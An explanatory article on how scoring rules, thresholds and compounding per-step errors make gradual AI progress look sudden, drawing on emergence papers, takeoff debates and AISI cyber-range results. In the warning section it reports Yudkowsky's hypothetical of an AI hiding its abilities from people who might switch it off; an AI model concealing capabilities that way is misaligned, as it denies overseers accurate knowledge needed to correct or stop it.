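# How the choice of metric shapes whether AI progress looks gradual

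## What "gradual progress" means, and how a metric can hide it

People track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) indirectly, through measures such as test scores, the length of task a system can finish, and the money it brings in. A steady improvement in what AI systems can do may look flat on one measure and abrupt on another, so people who disagree about whether AI is advancing gradually can turn out to disagree only about which measure to use.

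Scott Alexander's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) covers a long argument between two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden transformation, and Paul Christiano, who expects a smoother one. As Alexander explains Yudkowsky's view, progress may look smooth in hindsight, when people know which metric to plot, even if it didn't look smooth at the time on the measures they cared about. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a gain on some benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Once people find the right metric, they see that the growth rate was constant.

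After t years the IQ in this story is 0.1 × 3^t. It passes the human average of 100 when 3^t = 1,000, after ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years. Alexander's own pairs are also roughly triplings, but they fall between the yearly values. Suppose that researchers cannot observe the IQ and can only set an exam, on which a system with IQ x scores 1 / (1 + (100/x)²). Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky proposed this hypothetical exam. A system at the human average gets half the marks.

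| Year | Effective IQ | Exam score | Gain over the year, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | below 0.01% | |
| 1 | 0.3 | below 0.01% | below 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | below 0.01% | below 0.01 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 5.6% | 4.9 |
| 6 | 72.9 | 34.7% | 29.1 |
| 7 | 218.7 | 82.7% | 48.0 |

The exam score barely changes for four years, then climbs by 82 points in the next three. After that there is little left to gain, and another tripling, to 656, adds only 15 points. The system improves by the same factor in year 6 as in every earlier year.

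The steady trend can still be recovered from the exam results. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones is (x/100)², which grows ninefold every year, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But drawing that line in the early years would require very precise scores. On a hundred-question version of the exam, the year-4 system has about an even chance of getting every question wrong.

The IQ scale here can't be taken literally, because human IQ ranks people around an average of 100, and an IQ of 0.1 or a tripled IQ has no meaning. Real AI systems are also strong at some tasks and weak at others, and there may be no single quantity that all the measures track. Alexander assumes a true scale on which growth is steady, but whether growth is steady is what people disagree about. His example therefore shows only that a jump in a score is not enough to establish a jump in ability, because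 steady growth in ability can also make a score jump.

### Ability, metrics and thresholds

The IQ in the story stands for underlying ability, which people want a metric to track but can only infer. A metric is a rule that turns an AI system's behavior, or the effects of that behavior, into a number. The exam and the revenue a company earns from the system are both metrics. A threshold is a level of ability at which a metric, a payoff or a rule switches from one result to another. A pass mark creates a threshold, and so does the point at which a system becomes reliable enough to sell.

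The most familiar metric in AI research is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmark graphs often have the date on the horizontal axis, but many have model scale or training compute instead. Model scale is the size of a system, usually measured by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. That number rose about a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms get more out of the same arithmetic, so some forecasters prefer "effective compute", which Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) explains as compute adjusted for progress in software.

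Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which describes an international scientific assessment, reports that training compute has grown exponentially since 2012 and that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Compute is an input to training, so even a perfectly smooth trend in compute doesn't show whether capabilities improve gradually.

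One technology usually has many metrics. AI Impacts, a research group that has searched the history of technology for abrupt changes, gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists possible metrics including the cotton a gin can process per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, the number of injuries to workers and the prevalence of gins. A new design might suddenly double the laboratory figure but leave the prevalence of gins almost unchanged for years, and graphs of both metrics would be accurate.

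A smooth graph can also mislead. Penn Treebank perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a standard collection of text, so lower is better. In the discussion that Alexander reports, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on this measure. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 had nonetheless gained abilities on other tasks that nobody had predicted, and that nothing about the scores marks the point where a laughable toy becomes a useful system. These observations are compatible, because the trend was real but people who followed it had no way of knowing what abilities further improvement would bring.

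### Three questions in one word

When people call progress gradual, they may mean that the trend has no sudden jumps, that it is slow, or that someone foresaw where it was going. Progress can easily be gradual in one of these senses but not in another.

A break in a trend is a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the word for an advance that pushes some progress metric substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work.) The unit of size is years of progress at the earlier rate:

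size = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

If a metric had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. By this measure, a record set in computer chess in 2007 was a discontinuity of a little over five years.

The formula needs an earlier rate, and AI Impacts leaves researchers to judge whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, and when it began. In the imaginary exam, that choice determines whether the 29-point gain in year 6 counts as a discontinuity. Against a straight line drawn from year 0 to year 5, the gain is a discontinuity of about 25 years, well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Against a straight line through years 4 and 5, it is about five years and does not count. Against an exponential there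 is no discontinuity, because the score had been growing almost ninefold a year and grew only sixfold in year 6. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases, which would give the right answer here, but someone who plotted the scores on ordinary axes could defend the 25-year figure in good faith.

The definition also differs from everyday usage in places. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress in a day, the size of the discontinuity is zero, although people would call the change sudden. The first step up from nothing has an infinite size, because there was no earlier progress to divide by, and AI Impacts deals with such cases separately. Under these conventions, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in its 2020 update, lists ten events that produced a clear discontinuity of more than a century "in at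 least one interesting metric", and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers looked for abrupt cases, so these counts are little evidence of how common such events are. An event can also be on the list because of one metric and be unremarkable on the others.

Progress can be gradual, in the sense of having no break, and still be extremely fast. Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest. No point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He has in mind a forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

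An exponential curve on ordinary axes looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point, so steepness ahead is not evidence of a break. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described technological progress this way in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve.

The phrase "slow takeoff" has caused much confusion. A takeoff is the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, compares two definitions of a slow one. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. For Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A transformation of the whole economy in six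 or seven years could therefore be slow for Christiano but moderate for Bostrom. Christiano's definition is also easy to meet by historical standards. When Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output, the only apparent cases of growth too fast to count as slow came before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this definition.

Alexander, while apologising for having used the term himself, also points out that a "slow" takeoff is ahead of a "fast" one at any given date before the two paths meet. In a slow takeoff, early AI systems speed up AI research a little, better ones speed it up more, and progress accelerates long before anything reaches human level. In a fast takeoff, none of this happens until some late insight. Readers who take "slow" to mean "a long way off" therefore have it backwards, and they will struggle with the title of the essay *Short timelines and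 slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which attributes to OpenAI a strategy based on that combination.

Even with a fixed definition, whether progress counts as gradual depends on what one measures. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not, and observes that AI may have little effect on total output until it has nearly reached the transformative level. Suppose, using Alexander's numbers again, that the AI sector's output starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while everything else produces a constant 100. Total output grows by 0.2 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the fourth and 84 percent in the seventh. This just fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because when output begins to double within a year, it has grown by a factor of only 1.98 over the previous four years. If the other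 sectors instead grow by 3 percent a year and the AI sector is unchanged, the factor is about 2.2 and the takeoff is slow.

Whether progress is gradual is a separate question from whether anyone foresaw it. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb correctly expected a leap in explosive power. A smooth trend can still surprise people if nobody was plotting it or nobody knew which abilities lay along it. It is therefore consistent for the 2026 assessment to report exponential growth in computing power and also call new AI capabilities unpredictable, as it does according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

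### What a warning depends on

Whether progress is gradual matters in practice mostly because it affects how much warning people get. Alexander argues that if progress is gradual, it will become obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation turns desperate. People can test systems slightly below human level, see how they behave, and involve governments. If progress is sudden, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and any safety work has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

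But people get that warning only through the measures they watch, and Alexander gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons why a smooth advance might not show up in them. Regulators may keep useful systems off the market, so that economic statistics barely move. A system that expects people to switch it off may also hide its abilities. If an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon, it has to hide them for only a year. This second reason depends on a large assumption, that the system has hostile aims and the skill to conceal them. The exam gives poor warning to anyone who reads its scores in the obvious way, even though the scores reflect real ability and nothing has been kept off the market.

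An official who sees the score rise from 0.7 to 5.6 percent in year 5, and assumes it will keep rising by the same number of points each year, will expect the system to reach 50 percent, the human average, in nine years. It gets there in about fifteen months. A government that has agreed to act when the score reaches 10 percent will have exactly one year before the system reaches the human average, because a system that scores 10 percent has an IQ of 33.3, which triples to 100 in a year. If the government had agreed to act at 1 percent, it would have two years and a month, provided the exam was precise enough to distinguish 1 percent from zero.

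## All-or-nothing scores: how steady improvement appears as a jump

Many AI tests give credit only when every part of an answer or task is right. A sum with one wrong digit gets zero, and so does a program that crashes on its last line. These scores can stay near zero for a long time while a system steadily improves, then climb quickly, because the system's chances of error compound over the length of the task.

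### Why long tasks look impossible and then easy

Suppose a task has k steps, and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all k steps right with probability p^k.

| Success rate per step | Five-step tasks finished | 32-step tasks finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 3.4% |
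| 95% | 77% | 19.4% |
| 98% | 90% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 95% | 72.5% |

The error rate per step halves between the first row and the second, and again between the second and the third. On 32-step tasks, the first halving adds about 3 percentage points to the success rate and the second adds 16. A third halving, to a success rate of 97.5 percent per step, would add another 25. Over the same three halvings, the success rate per step would rise by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The same steady halving of errors would therefore look like accelerating progress if whole tasks were graded, but slowing progress if each step were graded.

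The longer the task, the more reliable a system must be at each step before its success rate on the whole task rises sharply. A system has an even chance of finishing a task of k steps when its success rate per step, p, is 0.5^(1/k), which is 87 percent for a five-step task and 97.9 percent for a 32-step one. A system that improves from 98 to 99 percent per step doubles the length of task it finishes half the time, from about 34 steps to 69. A time horizon expresses progress in this way, with working time in place of steps.

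### When the steps are not independent

Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. If they are independent but differ in difficulty, the chance of finishing is the product of their separate probabilities, and one hard step can keep it low. Suppose a system succeeds 99.9 percent of the time at each of 31 steps and 10 percent of the time at the one remaining step. Its average success rate per step is 97 percent, for which p^k gives a completion rate of 39 percent, but it actually finishes only 10 percent of its tasks. If a new model gets the hard step right half the time, completions rise to 48 percent. This jump comes from one large gain at a single step rather than from many small gains multiplying.

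Difficulty also varies between tasks. Suppose a system gets 99.9 percent of steps right in half the tasks on a test and 90 percent in the other half, for an average of about 95 percent. From that average, the formula predicts that the system will finish 19 percent of 32-step tasks, but it finishes half of them, nearly all from the easy group. As systems improve, they start finishing the easy tasks before the hard ones, so the total score climbs more gradually than p^k predicts. The formula also underestimates completions when one mistake tends to cause others, because the errors are then concentrated in a few tasks and the rest have none.

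The simple picture fits even less well when systems can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a system gets each step right 80 percent of the time. Without retries, it finishes a 32-step task less than one time in a thousand. If it always notices a failure and can retry each step twice with the same chance of success, it eventually passes 99.2 percent of steps and finishes the task 77 percent of the time. Developers who taught a model only to check its work could therefore cause a large jump in completions without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

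The formula gives good reason to expect jumps on long tasks, but using it to convert an average success rate into a number of completions requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

### What a small test cannot detect

The number of items in a test also matters. On 100 items, a system can't score between zero and 1 percent. If its true success rate is 0.1 percent, it has about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of failing every item and scoring zero. The testers would need around 3,000 items for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

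A system that gets 80 percent of steps right has a 92 percent chance of scoring zero on a hundred 32-step tasks, the same score as a system that can't do any of the steps. If the testers graded every step separately, they would have 3,200 results and could estimate its per-step accuracy of 80 percent to within about one and a half points, provided the errors were roughly independent.

As a rule of thumb, if a system fails all n items, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For a hundred items, that limit is 3 percent. If the system fails all ten runs of a long, expensive task, the exact limit is 26 percent.

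### The claim that abilities emerge

These effects are central to a dispute about language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, the models stay close to random guessing up to some size and then do far better. Extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

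The examples cover several families of models, and many use tests from BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of over 200 tests. The testers usually put a few worked examples in the prompt and then asked a new question, without training the model further. On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models got almost nothing right across several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

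GPT-3 managed three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four or five digits. The formula p^k predicts this order, since a longer answer gives more chances for a mistake. But this is weak evidence for the formula, because longer sums also involve more carrying, which may make each digit harder.

Jumps also appear on tasks that don't require long answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model stayed at chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and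 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, without the major architectural changes they had suggested.

But the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

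They had also considered whether the scoring was responsible, and accepted that exact matching of long answers might make compounding small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks they checked the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct text (lower is better). The loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores did not. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation". Jumps also occurred on classification tasks such as MMLU, and all-or-nothing marking of final answers could not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rose above random. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which a jump would occur.

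### The metric explanation

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring probably fully explained the published cases. In this account, a model's error rate per token falls smoothly with size, and the metric turns this into a jump. Small test sets then miss the occasional successes of small models, and gaps between the sizes of the large models make it hard to see how scores rise.

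They illustrate this with a model in three lines, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant, α is a negative number and k is the number of tokens in the answer:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

probability of the right token = exp(−loss)

accuracy on the whole answer ≈ exp(−loss)^k = exp(−k × loss)

The first line is a scaling law, a regular relation between size and loss of a kind researchers have measured in many neural networks. The second follows from defining the loss as a negative logarithm. The third is p^k again. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose c is one billion parameters, the loss falls fourfold whenever N grows tenfold, and the answer has five tokens.

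| Parameters | Loss per token | Right token | All five right | Wrong tokens, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 4 | 2% | below 0.01% | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 0.06 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

Accuracy barely rises between the two smallest models, although the second gets 1.7 more tokens right out of five. The jump depends on how fast the loss falls as well as on the length of the answer. If the loss only halved with each tenfold increase in size, the billion-parameter model would still score 0.7 percent, but scores would then rise to 8 and 29 percent at the next two sizes, an increase few people would call sudden.

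Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent and that the error rate varies within an answer. They also acknowledge that an approximation in their appendix is mathematically crude. They defend their model by pointing out that its curves are similar in shape to the published ones, so the support for their explanation has to come from the tests they ran.

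For the first test, they had four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scored by accuracy, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under this score, which corresponds roughly to the last column of the table, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more problems and found that every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

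The answers were identical under both scores, so the scoring must have changed the shape of the graph. It is less clear whether the smooth curve tracks the ability to do arithmetic. A model can reduce its edit distance by learning that the product of two two-digit numbers usually has four digits, without learning to multiply. Scoring above chance also shows little, since a random four-digit guess is right about once in 9,000 tries. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the 26-fold gap between the largest two is too wide to show whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually between them.

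In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues searched published BIG-Bench results for jumps. They used an emergence score, which divides a model family's whole gain by the typical difference between one model and the next size up. A family whose models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, from smallest to largest, gets a 4, and one whose models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 gets a 40. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92 percent of the cases were measured with one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple choice grade.

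Exact string match is an all-or-nothing score for text, and multiple choice grade is one for classification tasks. Multiple choice grade gives a mark only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no marks to full marks. Its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. A whole test jumps in this way only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size. If they switch at different sizes, the total rises smoothly even under an all-or-nothing metric.

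The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without a base rate. If BIG-Bench scores most of its tasks by those two metrics, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. LaMDA, whose outputs were public, provides better evidence because the two kinds of metric can be compared directly. Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade and scored them by Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared.

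They also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some would show a jump by chance. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, which is still enough to produce a few striking graphs by chance.

In the third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the share of successes jumped for certain cutoffs. In two further experiments, networks classified handwritten characters and digits, and an ability seemed to emerge suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a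 whole set right. These experiments show that harsh scoring is enough to produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models, since a researcher who is free to choose the cutoff can usually find one that creates a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the published cases of emergent abilities, but they say language models may still have such abilities. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists some tasks on which scores jump even with partial credit.

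Both sides found smooth improvement while scores stayed flat, but they still disagree about whether anyone could have used it to predict the jump. The formula makes prediction difficult because it turns a small error in the success rate per step into a large error in the predicted score. If a forecaster expects a rate of 97 percent per step and the true rate is 98 percent, they will predict that a system finishes 38 percent of 32-step tasks, but it will finish 52 percent. To forecast an all-or-nothing score, people need a very precise estimate of the success rate per step and must also know how the errors combine.

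### A 32-step test in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has a test that records both partial and complete success. The test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compares two Anthropic models on this test. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32 in ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten runs, the first model to do so.

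The average number of steps completed therefore rose from 50 to 69 percent of the total. Someone who counted only full completions would have seen no progress in any model before Mythos Preview.

The number of completed runs kept changing quickly. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished three. The newer Mythos Preview also finished three of ten runs on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial control systems, but AISI cautioned that the earlier version's failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking them, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network.

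To see how well p^k fits The Last Ones, suppose that a run goes through the steps in order and ends at the first one it can't pass. The average number of steps completed is then

p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

and each average in AISI's results implies a value of p, from which one can calculate the expected number of completions.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success rate per step | Expected completions in ten runs | Actual completions |
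| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

On this reading, Mythos Preview's error rate per step is roughly half that of Opus 4.6, which is enough to explain why it sometimes finishes when Opus 4.6 never did. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, but ten runs are too few to rule the formula out. If it is right, Opus 4.6 had about a 9 percent chance of failing all ten runs, and Mythos Preview had about a 25 percent chance of finishing three or fewer.

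The lengths of the runs also suggest that the steps aren't equally hard. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs made up 96 of these, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had the same chance of stopping a run, unfinished runs would average about 13. The model seems to have completed the earlier steps more reliably than the formula predicts and then reached harder ones.

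AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that this kind of result doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for one particular step or can't sustain a plan over a long task. If one step is responsible, a later model that masters it could jump ahead on both average steps and completions.

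Averages can also hide differences of this kind. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same simulation. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed well below the most recent leading models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it got about halfway through the attack, close to Opus 4.6's average. But two models can both average 16 steps if one always stops at step 16 and the other finishes half its runs and fails immediately in the rest.

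The success rate per step also depends on the token budget. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and the models kept making progress as they used more of them. The p in the table is therefore the chance of getting past a step, including any retries, before the budget runs out.

AISI has since built harder simulations. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces one of them, Zero Energy, a better-secured network in which the designers planted no attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. A setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

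Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as calling this part of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The advance may well have been rapid, but its size is very uncertain when the record goes from no attempts completed to all of them completed. Suppose Zero Energy also had 32 equally difficult steps and Sol had twelve attempts. Twelve failures would be compatible with a success rate per step as high as 95.4 percent, and twelve successes with a rate as low as 99.2 percent. Going from the first rate to the second would mean cutting errors sixfold, which is a lot of progress but far less than going from incapable to perfect.

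### When only the finished task counts

One reply to the metric explanation is that users often care about the all-or-nothing score. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program that doesn't start is of little use to the customer who ordered it. For these users, the jump in usefulness when a system begins to finish tasks is real.

The reply is right about usefulness in such cases, because steady improvement per step can cause a sudden change in what people get out of a system. But that doesn't mean the system's ability changed suddenly, or that the change came without warning. A developer who recorded the success rate per step would have seen it rise from 80 to 90 to 95 percent while customers still found the system useless.

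Half-finished work is also useful more often than the reply implies. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time makes 1.6 errors on average in a 32-step task. If a person can find and correct each error in a few minutes, the system may already save most of the labour, although it finishes only one task in five unaided. An intruder who completed only 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network would still worry the network's owner.

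Even when only a finished task is useful, users differ in how many attempts they can make. A system that finishes 19 percent of its tasks has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. That is good enough for a mathematician whose software can check proofs automatically, since failed attempts do little harm, but not for someone who must send a payment correctly the first time. The mathematician could therefore find the system valuable at a success rate of 95 percent per step, while the person making the payment might need 99.9 percent or more.

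The reply also holds only if the test fails the same work the user would reject. Under exact string match, a correct answer in different words scores zero, though most users would accept it.

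## Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Some jumps remain even under scores that give credit for partial success, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't cause every jump. On some tests, models stay at the level of guessing and then start to improve, even when researchers record the exact probability the models give to the right answer. Researchers have also found sudden changes on groups of questions, and inside networks, while the average looked smooth or flat.

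### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models of the same basic design, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Each learned from 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same collection of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) and gave it twelve tests. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the text a model learns from, instead of against size or compute.

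Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. (At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is e^−2.2, or 11 percent.) The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The eight included RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format much like MMLU's, so format alone can't explain the delayed improvement. Du and colleagues suspect the delay occurs because the four tests are harder.

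They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous scores. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement reflected no knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its confidence on option A has squared errors that add up to 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25 percent averages 0.75. Moving from certainty to an even spread therefore halves the Brier score, even though the model has learned nothing about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models scored that low only after passing the threshold.

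This directly challenges the metric explanation, because the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. Du and colleagues reply that on the four tasks the 2023 paper plotted, only the largest model did better than it would have by spreading probability evenly across the options. They assume that the paper divided its scores by the number of options, which they infer from how low the scores are. If they are right, the smooth curves largely show smaller models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

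The curves on these graphs still bend, but they don't jump. Once the loss fell below the threshold, scores rose gradually as it kept falling. Someone extrapolating from the earlier checkpoints would have predicted no progress, but would have seen the ability improve gradually by testing every new checkpoint.

The threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

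L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears at loss η, it appears at size

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If L∞ were 1.7 and α were 0.25 (invented values), the ability would appear at 16 times N₀ with a loss threshold of 2.2, and at 39 times N₀ with a threshold of 2.1. A small error in the estimated threshold would therefore make the forecast of the necessary size wrong by more than a factor of two.

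The evidence has gaps. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores on only two of the four tests, and they scored the word problems by exact match. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text mixture and tokenizer. They confirmed the general link between loss and scores on two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but couldn't look for the threshold there because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and the intermediate LLaMA checkpoints weren't public.

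### Opposite trends that cancel

A flat average may hide a lot of movement. Suppose a four-option test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and four models get these scores:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 billion | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 30 billion | 60% | 30% | 45% |

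The scores on the two halves of the test were changing in opposite directions all along, but the score on the whole test stayed at chance for three models and then jumped 20 points with the fourth.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern in real results from 56 models on six multiple-choice tests. For each test, they identified by eye the training compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for MMLU, and used the models below that point to rank the questions by difficulty. Their continuous score is −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability given to all the options. As compute increased, the score on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while the score on the hardest questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until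 the score on the easiest questions began to rise again, at about the point where accuracy began its sharp rise.

Larger models may do worse on hard questions because they learn enough to be misled. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy" and only 18 percent to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", as if they had ignored the word "doesn't". For easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent, in which larger networks first fit chance patterns in their training data too closely and then, at still larger sizes, generalise better. Their example of the rise and fall is a question about what people make from cacao seeds. As Pythia models grew from 70 million parameters to 160 million and then 1 billion, the probability they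 gave to chocolate rose from 37 percent to 71 percent and then fell to 32 percent. The examples are hand-picked, and the explanations are tentative.

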